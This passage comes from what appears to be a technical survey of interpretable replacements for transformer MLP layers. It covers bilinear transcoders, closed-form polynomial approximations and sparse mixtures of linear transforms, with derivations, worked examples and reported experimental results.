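R is a rotation, so ρ_k has length 1. Then Q_k(ĉ + ρ_k) = ½(ĉ + ρ_k) and Q_k(ĉ − ρ_k) = −½(ĉ − ρ_k), so these two vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues +½ and −½. The other three eigenvalues are zero. Both eigenvectors combine the context with the direction in u that output k depends on.

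In the running example, the first output is −c·u_2, and u_2 is −0.2. When c is 1, the positive eigenvector contributes ¼(1 + 0.2)² = 0.36 and the negative one contributes −¼(1 − 0.2)² = −0.16, for a total of 0.2, as required. When c is 0, the contributions are 0.01 and −0.01, which cancel.

The bilinear solution needs half as many units as the ReLU solution because a product works for both positive and negative u_i. Both solutions have an L0 of 0.4. All four bilinear units share the same row of W, so the weights show directly that c gates the whole map.

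Products don't remove the rank limit, though. The Jacobian of a bilinear layer is

J_g(x) = Σ_j p_j [(w_j · x) v_j + (v_j · x) w_j]ᵀ

and each active unit still adds at most 1 to its rank. The difference from a transcoder feature is that the direction a unit responds to, the vector in square brackets, changes with the input.

Products also can't do everything that thresholds can. Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, and doubling the input quadruples the output, so it can't copy its input or pass on a constant. Adding biases b and b′ to the readings corrects this:

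(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + b′) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (b′ ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ b′

The three parts are a quadratic, a linear and a constant term. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* that training often fails to use this flexibility and instead approximates constants with quadratic terms.

Even with biases, a bilinear unit has no cut-off to set negative outputs to zero. Without its ReLU, the previous section's detector for a sum s of 5 computes (s − 4)(6 − s). This is 1 when s is 5 and 0 when s is 4 or 6, but −3 when s is 3 or 7 and −8 when s is 2 or 8. The output is positive only at 5, but making it zero at every other sum requires a threshold after the product.

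### Models trained with bilinear layers

Sharkey proposed building language models with bilinear layers from the start. Earlier work had traced computations in attention-only transformers by multiplying out their weight matrices, but ordinary MLP layers prevented researchers from extending this to full transformers. Sharkey argued that bilinear layers would remove this obstacle. More speculatively, he suggested that researchers might study how a model constructs its features instead of listing them all, since a large model could have exponentially many.

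The proposal is only practical if such models perform well. Pearce and colleagues compared activation functions in a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. With equal amounts of data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated layer now common in large models. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs trained models of about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. The polynomial variants did much worse in smaller models. Riggs suspects this was because the training recipe had been tuned for standard attention at that size.

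The first detailed studies of trained bilinear weights used image classifiers. The workshop paper *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It took the output direction for each digit as q and displayed the eigenvectors of the digit's interaction matrix as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

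In the later paper, the two leading positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two respond to its bottom part. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The eigenvector images also showed overfitting. Without regularization, the eigenvectors concentrated on outlying pixels, and adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

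A test with a known answer supports these readings. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task from an interpretability challenge, where the correct answer is "true" if an image resembles a particular handwritten 1 or that image with its shades inverted. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the hidden target image. One eigenvector can cover both cases because squaring discards the sign of the match. The researchers also used eigenvectors to construct patterns from the weights of an MNIST model, without running it. Adding these patterns to images made the model misclassify them, so the eigenvectors do affect its behaviour.

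### Finding circuits in language models

In a deep language model, the directions that matter at a middle layer aren't known in advance. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers in a six-layer model, then rewrote each layer's tensor in terms of SAE features. If input features i and j have decoder directions d_i and d_j, and Q_t is the interaction matrix for output feature t, the pair's weight in t is d_iᵀQ_t d_j. For any one text, only pairs whose features are both active contribute.

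They describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. An output feature in layer 4 activates on negations such as "not" and "never" and reverses the sentiment of the words the model expects next. Among its inputs, negation features interact strongly with sentiment features, while features of the same kind interact only weakly. Both kinds must therefore be present for the output feature to activate, as in a logical AND.

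The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Because they are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as on the test task, the circuit is close to a product of a negation reading and a sentiment reading. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

Many other features have a similarly simple structure. Across three models of up to 335 million parameters, approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and those using two had a correlation above 0.75 for most features. These figures include only inputs on which the feature is active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained.

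The result also depends on the SAE. When the researchers trained an SAE 16 times longer, its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. This kind of analysis starts from the model's weights but still depends on features learned from data. Pearce and colleagues add that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, which real concepts need not be, and that a single eigenvector may mix several concepts.

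### Converting a pretrained model

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear σ and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. An experiment in the 2024 workshop paper points the other way. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg converted TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, by fine-tuning it. Its gates use the function

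Swish_β(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

with β equal to 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes linear and the layer bilinear. Lowering β gradually and setting it to 0 at the start led to the same final loss.

TinyLlama had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. After 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, the bilinear version had a validation loss of 2.354 and was still improving. The fairest comparison is with the original model fine-tuned on the same kind of text, which reached 2.294 after 105 million tokens and then stopped improving. Pearce and colleagues describe a later run in which the gap was about 0.05 after 400 million tokens.

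A bilinear model has no error term for its MLP layers, because the tensor represents each layer exactly. Dropping small eigenvalues or describing the input with an SAE reintroduces error. But the converted TinyLlama is a different model from the original, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that fine-tuning may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend deploying the bilinear version as well as studying it.

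When the original layer is bilinear, researchers can also check a replacement without data. Two bilinear layers with the same symmetrized tensor compute the same function, even if their weight matrices differ. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to define a similarity score, a kind of cosine between tensors, which is 1 only if the two functions are equal up to a positive scale factor.

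They tested the score on a classifier for photographs of house numbers. During further training, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelled those images "9". Comparing the models on clean images didn't reveal the change, but the tensor score detected it and located it in the output for 9. A score like this should also detect the memorizing feature in Olah's toy model, a feature that changes the function mainly near one point. However, the score only works when both layers are polynomial, so it can't compare a bilinear transcoder with an ordinary MLP layer.

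### Bilinear transcoders for Pythia-410m

To explain an existing model without changing it, a researcher has to train a bilinear replacement for each of its MLP layers. Riggs trained replacements for all 24 MLP layers of Pythia-410m, an open model with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, and published them as *Pythia-410m Bilinear MLP Transcoders*. Each replacement has 4,096 hidden units and was trained on 3,000 batches of 512.

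| Layers | FVU | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0075 | 99.2% |
| 1–2 | 0.167–0.174 | 82.6–83.2% |
| 3–22 | 0.037–0.066 | 93.4–96.3% |
| 23 | 0.0259 | 97.4% |

The replacements explain over 82% of the variance in every layer and over 93% in 22 of the 24, with an average FVU of 0.0657. Products of linear functions of the input can therefore reproduce most of the output of layers that contain no explicit products.

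These numbers don't show how much of the fit requires products, because the documentation gives no score for a purely linear replacement. It also doesn't report the change in cross-entropy or the KL divergence when the replacements run inside the model. The documentation lists per-batch normalization, which can change how much each part of the output counts towards FVU.

The exact form of the layer is also unclear. The documentation gives it as

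output = W_left(x ⊙ (W_right x)) + bias

This can't be right, because x has 1,024 entries and W_right x has 4,096, and an entry-by-entry product needs equal lengths. The accompanying sample code does run, but it computes something else. It multiplies every entry of x by every entry of W_right x and then sums over the entries of x, which reduces to

output = (Σ_i x_i) · W_left W_right x + bias

This is one fixed linear map scaled by the sum of the input's entries. It has one gate rather than 4,096, and the large hidden layer would serve no purpose, since W_left W_right is a single 1,024×1,024 matrix.

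The size of the saved files suggests that Riggs trained the standard form, P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]. Each checkpoint in the *hnn_transcoders* repository is 101 MB. Three matrices of 4,096×1,024 numbers at four bytes each take up 50.3 MB, and the optimizer, Muon, stores one more number per weight, which doubles this to 100.7 MB. The two matrices in the printed formula would bring the total to only about 67 MB. This evidence is indirect, because two matrices would also take up 100.7 MB if the optimizer had stored two numbers per weight, as Adam does.

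The hidden units appear to be dense. The documentation mentions no sparsity penalty, TopK rule or L0, and the product of two linear functions of the input is almost never exactly zero. Pythia's own MLP layers also have 4,096 neurons, so each transcoder has as many hidden units as the layer it replaces, and 50% more weights. Using products instead of neurons allows the layer to be analyzed by eigendecomposition, but it doesn't give a short list of active features for each token. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a sparse bilinear transcoder.

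### Attribution to pairs of features

Suppose the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of n active features, x = Σ_i a_i d_i, with the normalization factor held fixed as before. The output along q is

q · g(x) = Σ_i a_i² d_iᵀQd_i + 2 Σ_{i<j} a_i a_j d_iᵀQd_j

The first sum has n terms, one for each feature paired with itself. The second has n(n − 1)/2, one for each pair of different features. Together they have up to n(n + 1)/2 terms, and their total is exact. The weights d_iᵀQd_j don't depend on the prompt, so a bilinear layer has fixed connection weights, as a transcoder does, but each weight applies to a pair of features. If the readings have biases, the constant 1 acts as one more feature, and its products with the other features are ordinary linear edges.

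The number of pair terms grows quadratically with the number of active features. Twenty earlier layers with 47 active features each would supply 940 features at one position. A later transcoder feature would have 940 direct edges from them, while one output direction of a bilinear layer would have 442,270 pair terms. If the input also includes an error vector ε from an earlier layer, ε interacts with every feature i through the term 2a_i d_iᵀQε, so part of each feature's influence is unexplained.

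Linear edges return if we hold one factor fixed. Record the readings Wx on the prompt and treat them as constants, as one does with attention weights. The layer then becomes the fixed matrix P diag(Wx) V, where diag(Wx) has the recorded readings on its diagonal, and the edge from feature i is

a_i q · P diag(Wx) V d_i

The edges sum to the exact output along q, and one backward pass computes them all. But the graph treats the gate as fixed. On the test task, with c = 1 and u_2 = −0.2, the graph attributes the first output, 0.2, entirely to u_2 and has no edge from the context. When c is 0, every edge is zero, and the graph doesn't show why.

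The choice of which factor to freeze can be arbitrary. Swapping w_j and v_j changes the graph but not the layer. If we freeze the readings of u instead, the context receives the full 0.2 and u_2 receives nothing. Averaging the two graphs gives the context and u_2 0.1 each, and in general gives feature i the share a_i d_iᵀQx. These shares sum to the right total and don't depend on how we label the factors. Still, they hide the interaction, since removing either the context or u_2 would remove the whole 0.2.

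The exact calculation takes much less computation when the interaction matrix is low-rank. Each z_i · x is linear in the features, so a researcher can attribute it with n ordinary edges and then square the total. If two eigenvectors suffice, as they roughly do for the negation feature, 940 input features need 1,880 edges instead of 442,270 pair terms. The researcher can still recover the pair terms from these edges, but dropping the other eigenvectors adds a new source of error.

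Sparse hidden units would help in a similar way. If K units are active, a graph could include both readings of each unit as nodes, which requires 2K linear attributions followed by K products. A dense layer of 4,096 units would require 8,192 linear attributions at every position.

### Sparse quadratic units in autoencoders

The closest evidence on whether sparse products would be interpretable comes from bilinear autoencoders. These model representations and not the computation of an MLP layer. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use units of the form

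f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x)

Instead of reconstructing the vector x, they reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of its entries. For a vector of dimension d this matrix has d² entries, which would be too many to compute for every token. They avoid constructing it by expanding the squared error into

fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴, where K_ij = (l_i · l_j)(r_i · r_j)

A sparsity penalty encourages each unit to concentrate its activation on few tokens. For one unit's activations f over n tokens, the penalty is

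(‖f‖₁/‖f‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

which is 0 if a single token accounts for all the activation and 1 if every token contributes equally. It depends only on relative sizes, so training can't lower it by shrinking all the activations. Nor does it set small activations exactly to zero, as TopK does, so an attribution graph built from such units would still need a cut-off.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to Qwen 3.5 0.8B. They compared units that square a single reading, units that combine a few squares from a shared dictionary, and unrestricted quadratic units. Reconstruction improved in that order across the layers they tested.

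With the restricted combinations, five dimensions captured most of what a typical unit responds to. Some units were easy to describe. One activates on years, and another is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". The unrestricted units were mostly full-rank, so the simple structure appeared only when training required it. A bilinear transcoder may need a similar restriction to keep its interaction matrices readable.

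Individual units weren't very stable across autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Agreement between single units was 15% to 50%, while agreement between the spaces they covered was more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested how removing a unit affects the model.

*PolySAE* (2026) introduces quadratic terms differently, using an ordinary sparse encoder and a decoder that adds products of the active features, but it too reconstructs representations. Two-stage replacements also multiply sparse features, but they model the MLP computation itself. One can also derive a quadratic approximation directly from an MLP layer's weights, without training.

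## Polynomial approximations in closed form

A polynomial approximation replaces an MLP layer with a weighted sum of its inputs and their products, up to a chosen degree. A quadratic approximation has the same form as a bilinear layer with biases, so the same eigendecomposition applies. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best-fitting polynomial from a trained layer's weights, without running the model on any data. The method requires an assumption about the layer's inputs, and adding units can't reduce the polynomial's error.

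*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) proposed an earlier method that uses Taylor expansions of the activation function. A Taylor expansion is most accurate near one point, and Morala and colleagues constrain the network during training to keep the calculation manageable. Belrose and Rigg instead minimize the average squared error over a distribution of inputs.

### The derivation

Belrose and Rigg assume that the input x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean and covariance, so it assumes no further structure. They chose it to learn about the model rather than the data, since it is unclear how much a sparse autoencoder's features reflect the model and how much they reflect the data.

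The best linear approximation Bx + a is the ordinary least-squares solution:

B = Cov[MLP(x), x] Σ⁻¹

a = E[MLP(x)] − Bμ

For a general distribution, one would estimate these averages from samples. With Gaussian inputs, the preactivations y = W_1 x + b_1 are Gaussian too. If neuron i's preactivation has mean m_i and standard deviation s_i, its average activation is an integral over one variable. For ReLU it is

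E[ReLU(y_i)] = m_i Φ(m_i/s_i) + s_i φ(m_i/s_i)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. A result called Stein's lemma gives the covariances:

Cov[σ(y_i), x_j] = E[σ'(y_i)] Cov[y_i, x_j]

Substituting this into the formula for B cancels Σ and leaves

B = W_2 diag(E[σ'(y)]) W_1

The best linear approximation therefore replaces each neuron's activation function with a line with the function's average slope. For ReLU, that slope is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. B is also the layer's average Jacobian over the assumed inputs.

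For a quadratic approximation, Belrose and Rigg treat every product x_k x_l as an additional input and repeat the regression. This requires averages of σ(y_i) x_k x_l, which involve three correlated variables. They split each input into a part that depends on y_i and an independent remainder, x_k = α_k + β_k y_i + ε_k, and multiply out:

E[σ(y_i) x_k x_l] = β_k β_l E[σ(y_i) y_i²] + (α_k β_l + α_l β_k) E[σ(y_i) y_i] + (α_k α_l + E[ε_k ε_l]) E[σ(y_i)]

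(The last bracket in the paper has a product where this sum should be.) Every remaining average involves only y_i. The same split works for higher degrees and for GLUs, whose units add one more factor to the product.

For a plain MLP layer with a single Gaussian as input, the answer simplifies to one parabola per neuron:

q_i(y) = E[σ(y_i)] + E[σ'(y_i)] (y − m_i) + ½ E[σ''(y_i)] ((y − m_i)² − s_i²)

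These are the first three terms of a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that cutting the series off at any degree gives the best approximation of that degree. The approximation keeps the layer's weight matrices and changes only the activation functions.

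### One neuron by hand

Take a ReLU neuron whose preactivation z is standard normal. Its average activation is 1/√(2π), its average slope is ½, and the average of its second derivative, which comes entirely from the kink at zero, is φ(0) = 1/√(2π). The best quadratic fit is therefore

q(z) = 1/√(2π) + z/2 + (z² − 1)/(2√(2π))

The variance of ReLU(z) is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The linear term contributes 0.25 to this total, and the quadratic term adds 1/(4π), or about 0.080. The linear fit therefore explains about 73% of the variance and the quadratic fit about 97%.

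The fit is close for typical values of z and poor for extreme ones. At z = 2 it gives 1.997, where the neuron gives 2. At z = 5 it gives 7.7 instead of 5, and at z = −5 it gives 2.7 instead of 0. The slope can be far off even where the output is nearly correct. At z = −2 the output is −0.003 instead of 0, but the slope is −0.3 instead of 0.

Raising the polynomial's degree improves the fit slowly. The cubic and all higher odd-degree terms are zero, so a cubic fit is no better than a quadratic one. The exact series in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) implies that a polynomial explains 98.6% of the variance at degree 4 and 99.2% at degree 6. The bounds in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) imply that halving the root-mean-square error eventually requires multiplying the degree by about 2.5.

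These figures depend on the neuron being active half the time. Lowering the mean of its preactivation, with the standard deviation still 1, gives much worse fits:

| Mean preactivation | Inputs on which the neuron is active | Variance explained by linear fit | Variance explained by quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 80% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% | 35% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.9% | 6% |

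Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, describe such a neuron as a small wedge at the far end of the number line. A parabola can't stay flat over most inputs and then rise steeply over a few, so in the third row of the table, the fit gives only 0.29 when the neuron's activation is 1.

A quadratic can approximate a whole layer better than it approximates the individual neurons. If two unbiased neurons have preactivations with a correlation of 0.3, the covariance between their linear parts is more than a thousand times the covariance between the parts that a quadratic misses. When an output adds many such neurons with weights of the same sign, the linear parts accumulate and the errors mostly average out. If the weights have mixed signs, the linear parts can cancel, which makes the error a larger share of the output.

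### Gated units are piecewise quadratic

Most modern language models use GLUs, which a quadratic fits only locally, as Queiruga (2026) explains in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*. A ReLU-gated unit computes ReLU(g)·u, where g and u are both linear in the input. The unit outputs the product gu, which is exactly quadratic, when g is positive, and zero when g is negative. The boundaries g = 0 of all the units divide the input space into regions, and the layer is a different quadratic in each. Smooth gates such as Swish blur the boundaries, but they also approach g when g is large and positive.

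Queiruga shows that these regions make GLUs efficient at approximating smooth functions of one variable. With n units, the root-mean-square error can fall as 1/n³, compared with 1/n² for a plain ReLU layer, which is piecewise linear. On one test function, the measured exponents were −3.08 for the GLU and −2.13 for the ReLU layer. The advantage was smaller on most problems with more inputs and disappeared on a dataset of California house prices, and Queiruga cautions that it may not dominate in large models. A single global quadratic has only one region, so it lacks this source of accuracy.

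Suppose g and u are independent and standard normal. The best quadratic fit to ReLU(g)·u is

u (1/√(2π) + g/2)

The factor u uses up one degree of the quadratic, so the fit can only represent the gate as a linear function of g. This fit explains 82% of the variance, while a cubic, which allows a quadratic function of g, would explain 98%. At g = −2, where the gate is closed, the unit outputs 0 but the fit outputs −0.6u. If g has a mean of −2, so that the gate is open on only 2.3% of inputs, the best quadratic explains 10% of the variance.

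### Experiments on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested their approximations on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to classify MNIST digits. They assumed the inputs followed a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the means and covariances of the real images. This assumption suits MNIST unusually well, since people find it hard to distinguish the mixture's samples from real digits.

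Belrose and Rigg fitted linear and quadratic approximations to checkpoints saved during training. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell for both in the first few hundred steps. The linear FVU began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic FVU stayed nearly constant. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mainly quadratic features. At the end of training, the quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The initial fall didn't appear when they measured KL divergence instead, so the evidence that the network first becomes simpler is weaker than the evidence that it later becomes more complex.

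The quadratic results came from a closed-form solution that was then fine-tuned. A 784-pixel image has 307,720 quadratic terms, so the regression would need a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the solution for standard normal inputs, where this matrix is diagonal, and then fine-tuned the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They also measured FVU on samples from the mixture rather than on the images.

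Adversarial examples built from the linear approximation tested whether the approximations capture something the network uses. The singular value decomposition of the linear approximation's coefficients ranks directions in pixel space by their effect on the output, and the top directions were removed from every test image. Removing four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. The network's accuracy fell at almost exactly the same rate as that of its approximations. This is good evidence that the linear directions causally affect the network's output, but it doesn't test the quadratic terms separately.

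### When inputs are not Gaussian

The test task shows how the distributional assumption can do damage. Its target, c · Ru, is itself quadratic, so a quadratic fitted to real inputs has an FVU of 0. Suppose, however, that the original layer is the eight-neuron ReLU solution, that the entries of u are uniform, and that we apply the closed-form method with a Gaussian matched to the inputs' mean and covariance. The result is

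(0.12 + 0.47c) Ru

When the context is on, the output is 59% of the correct size. When it is off, the output should be zero but is 12% of Ru. The FVU on real inputs is 0.30. The Gaussian includes values of c such as 0.5, which never occur, and fitting the layer's behaviour there makes the fit worse on real inputs. A mixture with one Gaussian for each value of c lowers the FVU to 0.06. The remaining error comes from values of u beyond ±1, which this mixture still includes.

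Evidence is mixed on whether MLP inputs in real language models are Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that hidden states before MLP layers are approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In some of the Qwen model's layers, one or two directions hold most of the variance. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measures the excess kurtosis of preactivations in a 12-block model. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian and high for heavy-tailed distributions. The median was about 0.5, but the first block's values ranged from 29 to 79. These figures describe the distribution across neurons on a single token, not one neuron's distribution across tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about the Gaussian assumption.

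Inputs can have non-Gaussian structure even when each coordinate looks Gaussian. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained small replacements for the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M. Some were ordinary dense layers, and others activated only a few of many single-neuron experts. On real activations, the sparse replacements sometimes matched the dense ones with an eighth as many active neurons. On Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, they had little or no advantage. Boix-Adsera didn't test polynomials, but the comparison shows that the Gaussian assumption discards the structure that makes sparse replacements work.

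Fitting to real activations avoids this problem. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) does this with linear maps, replacing one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. A small increase may only mean that the layer has little effect on predictions, and the average hides large increases on some tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss per token was 0.003, but for one token in 20 it was at least 0.45.

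Polynomial approximations may also fit larger models less well. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to zero, and found that larger models generally tolerated removing a larger share. If larger models rely more on neurons that are rarely strongly active, a global parabola will approximate them poorly. The 95% figure for MNIST therefore can't be extrapolated to language models, and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work.

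### Error and attribution

A closed-form fit has error from assuming Gaussian inputs and from the polynomial's limited degree. Belrose and Rigg recommend fine-tuning on real data when the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive, which reduces the first error but not the second. A wider transcoder can usually reach a lower error, but the best quadratic can't be improved by adding units because it already uses every possible pair of inputs. Belrose and Rigg concede that if the quadratic fits badly, their approach alone can do little to interpret the layer.

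Attribution quickly becomes impractical as the polynomial's degree rises. A quadratic requires attribution to pairs of features, as a bilinear transcoder does, and a cubic adds triples. For the 940 active input features in the previous section's example, the triples add about 139 million terms for each output direction.

The approximation also lacks a short list of active units. A ReLU neuron that is off on 98% of inputs contributes nothing to the output on those inputs, but the parabola that approximates it contributes a small amount on almost all of them. An attribution graph would include thousands of these small contributions and still leave much of the neuron's actual activity in the error term.

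## Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A single quadratic has to fit every input, so it handles rarely active neurons badly. A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) instead learns many linear maps and applies only a few to each token. Each map has its own gate, so a unit can apply a particular transformation only in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the design in July 2025 as a preliminary update. MOLTs have been more accurate than transcoders of the same size, but each MOLT unit applies a whole matrix, which is harder to interpret than the fixed vector a transcoder unit writes.

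### Gates and transforms

A MOLT computes

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

where t runs over the transforms. Each transform takes one linear reading of the input, e_t · x, and subtracts a threshold b_t. The nonlinearity φ, for example ReLU, sets the result to zero on most tokens. The number that remains is the gate, g_t. The matrix V_t compresses the input to r_t numbers, where r_t is the rank of the transform, and U_t maps those numbers back to the full width of the residual stream.

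The output of a transform, g_t U_t V_t x, can point in different directions on different inputs, unlike the output of a transcoder feature. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat transforms as descriptions of computation only. A researcher also needs a dictionary, such as an SAE, to describe the representations that a transform reads and writes.

The motivation is that transcoders "shatter" a computation into many small pieces. As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Absorption can also occur, where a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so the general feature no longer activates on them. The researchers' main example of shattering is the lookup table for addition.

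Barez and colleagues use modular addition to show how a MOLT could avoid this, with a rotation matrix in place of separate features. If the model represents a last digit a as a point on a circle at an angle of 36a degrees, adding 9 rotates the point by 324 degrees. A digit of 6 starts at 216 degrees and ends at 540, which is the same as 180, the angle for 5. Ten rank-2 transforms, one for each last digit of the second number, would replace the 100 entries of the lookup table. Whether a MOLT learns this solution depends on how the model represents numbers.

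A MOLT is closely related to a GLU. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r terms, each a column vector times a row vector, so a transform is equivalent to r hidden units of the form

ReLU(e_t · x − b_t)(v · x)

with a different v for each unit and the same gate for all of them. A MOLT whose transforms all had rank 1 could copy a ReLU-gated MLP layer exactly, with one transform per neuron. The MOLT's additional assumption is that many of these products share a condition, so that a researcher can describe them together.

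The condition for opening a gate is no more expressive than the condition for activating a transcoder feature. Both are thresholds on one linear function of the input, so no gate can open only when two numbers sum to 5.

### The sparsity penalty

Lindsey and colleagues train a MOLT to reproduce the MLP layer's output and add a penalty on

g_t ‖U_t V_t‖_F

for every transform, where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Without the norm, training could halve a gate and double its matrix, which would lower the penalty without changing the output. The norm also reflects how much a transform typically writes. If the entries of x are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared length of U_t V_t x is exactly ‖U_t V_t‖_F². Computing the norm doesn't require the full matrix, because

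‖U_t V_t‖_F² = trace(U_tᵀU_t V_t V_tᵀ)

involves only matrices of size r_t × r_t.

This penalty is lower when maps that are active together are combined into one. A 4×4 rotation has a Frobenius norm of 2. Splitting it into four rank-1 transforms, each with norm 1, would double the penalty when all the gates equal 1. With a tanh penalty, which the researchers also mention, the penalty is 0.96 for the single rotation and 3.05 for the four pieces.

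That helps if the four pieces belong to one operation, because the penalty favors keeping them together. But it would equally favor combining two unrelated operations that happened to be active on the same tokens.

### How many transforms of each rank

Separate full-rank transforms have too many parameters to be practical. Replacing one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B with 3,100 of them would take about 20 billion parameters, five times as many as the whole model has. MOLTs avoid this by limiting the rank of each transform, while Mixture of Decoders, introduced around the same time by Oldfield and coauthors, keeps full-rank transforms but has them share parameters.

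Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku from a mixture of ranks. They set the overall size with a number N and kept the proportions fixed:

| Rank of each transform | Number of transforms | Total rank | Share of all transforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | N | 512N | 3% |
| 256 | 2N | 512N | 6% |
| 128 | 4N | 512N | 13% |
| 64 | 8N | 512N | 26% |
| 32 | 16N | 512N | 52% |

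Halving the rank doubles the number of transforms, so every row has the same total rank and nearly the same number of parameters. More than half of the transforms have the lowest rank, but they account for only a fifth of the total rank of 2,560N. With the same number of parameters, this mixture outperformed one whose transforms all had the same rank. The researchers haven't fully explored other allocations.

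A transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r transcoder features. With N = 100, the 3,100 transforms would have about as many parameters as a transcoder with 258,000 features. On Gemma 3 4B, that would be about 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion if the transforms were full rank.

The minimum rank of 32 may affect interpretability. The rotation for adding 9 has rank 2, so a transform that performed it would have 30 spare dimensions. Training might leave these close to zero or fill them with other operations that are useful when the same gate is open.

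### One transform for the test task

The test task needs just one transform. Let e read the context c, set b to zero, and let UV ignore c and apply the rotation R to u. With a ReLU gate, the output is

f = ReLU(c) · Ru = c · Ru

This solution is exact, with an FVU of 0. When c is 1 and u is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), the gate is 1 and the transform outputs (0.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1). When c is 0, the gate is 0. When c is 1, the Jacobian with respect to u is R, so the alignment is 1. Like the bilinear solution, it works for values of c between 0 and 1.

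The transform has rank 4 and is active on 10% of inputs, so its L0 is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for both the ReLU transcoder and the bilinear layer. Weighting each active unit by its rank gives 0.4 for all three designs. The MOLT's L0 is lower only because it counts four dimensions as one unit.

On this task, the grouping simplifies the explanation because "apply R" describes the whole unit. But the task matches the MOLT's formula almost exactly, so it can't show whether real MLP layers divide into such operations.

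### The Jacobian with and without the gate

Write z_t for e_t · x − b_t, and let A be the set of active transforms. Differentiating the product of gate and transform gives

J_f(x) = Σ_{t∈A} [φ(z_t) U_t V_t + φ'(z_t) (U_t V_t x) e_tᵀ]

The term φ(z_t) U_t V_t describes how the output changes when the transform's input changes and the gate stays the same. The other term describes how the output grows or shrinks when the gate itself changes. Both terms begin with U_t, so together they have a rank of at most r_t:

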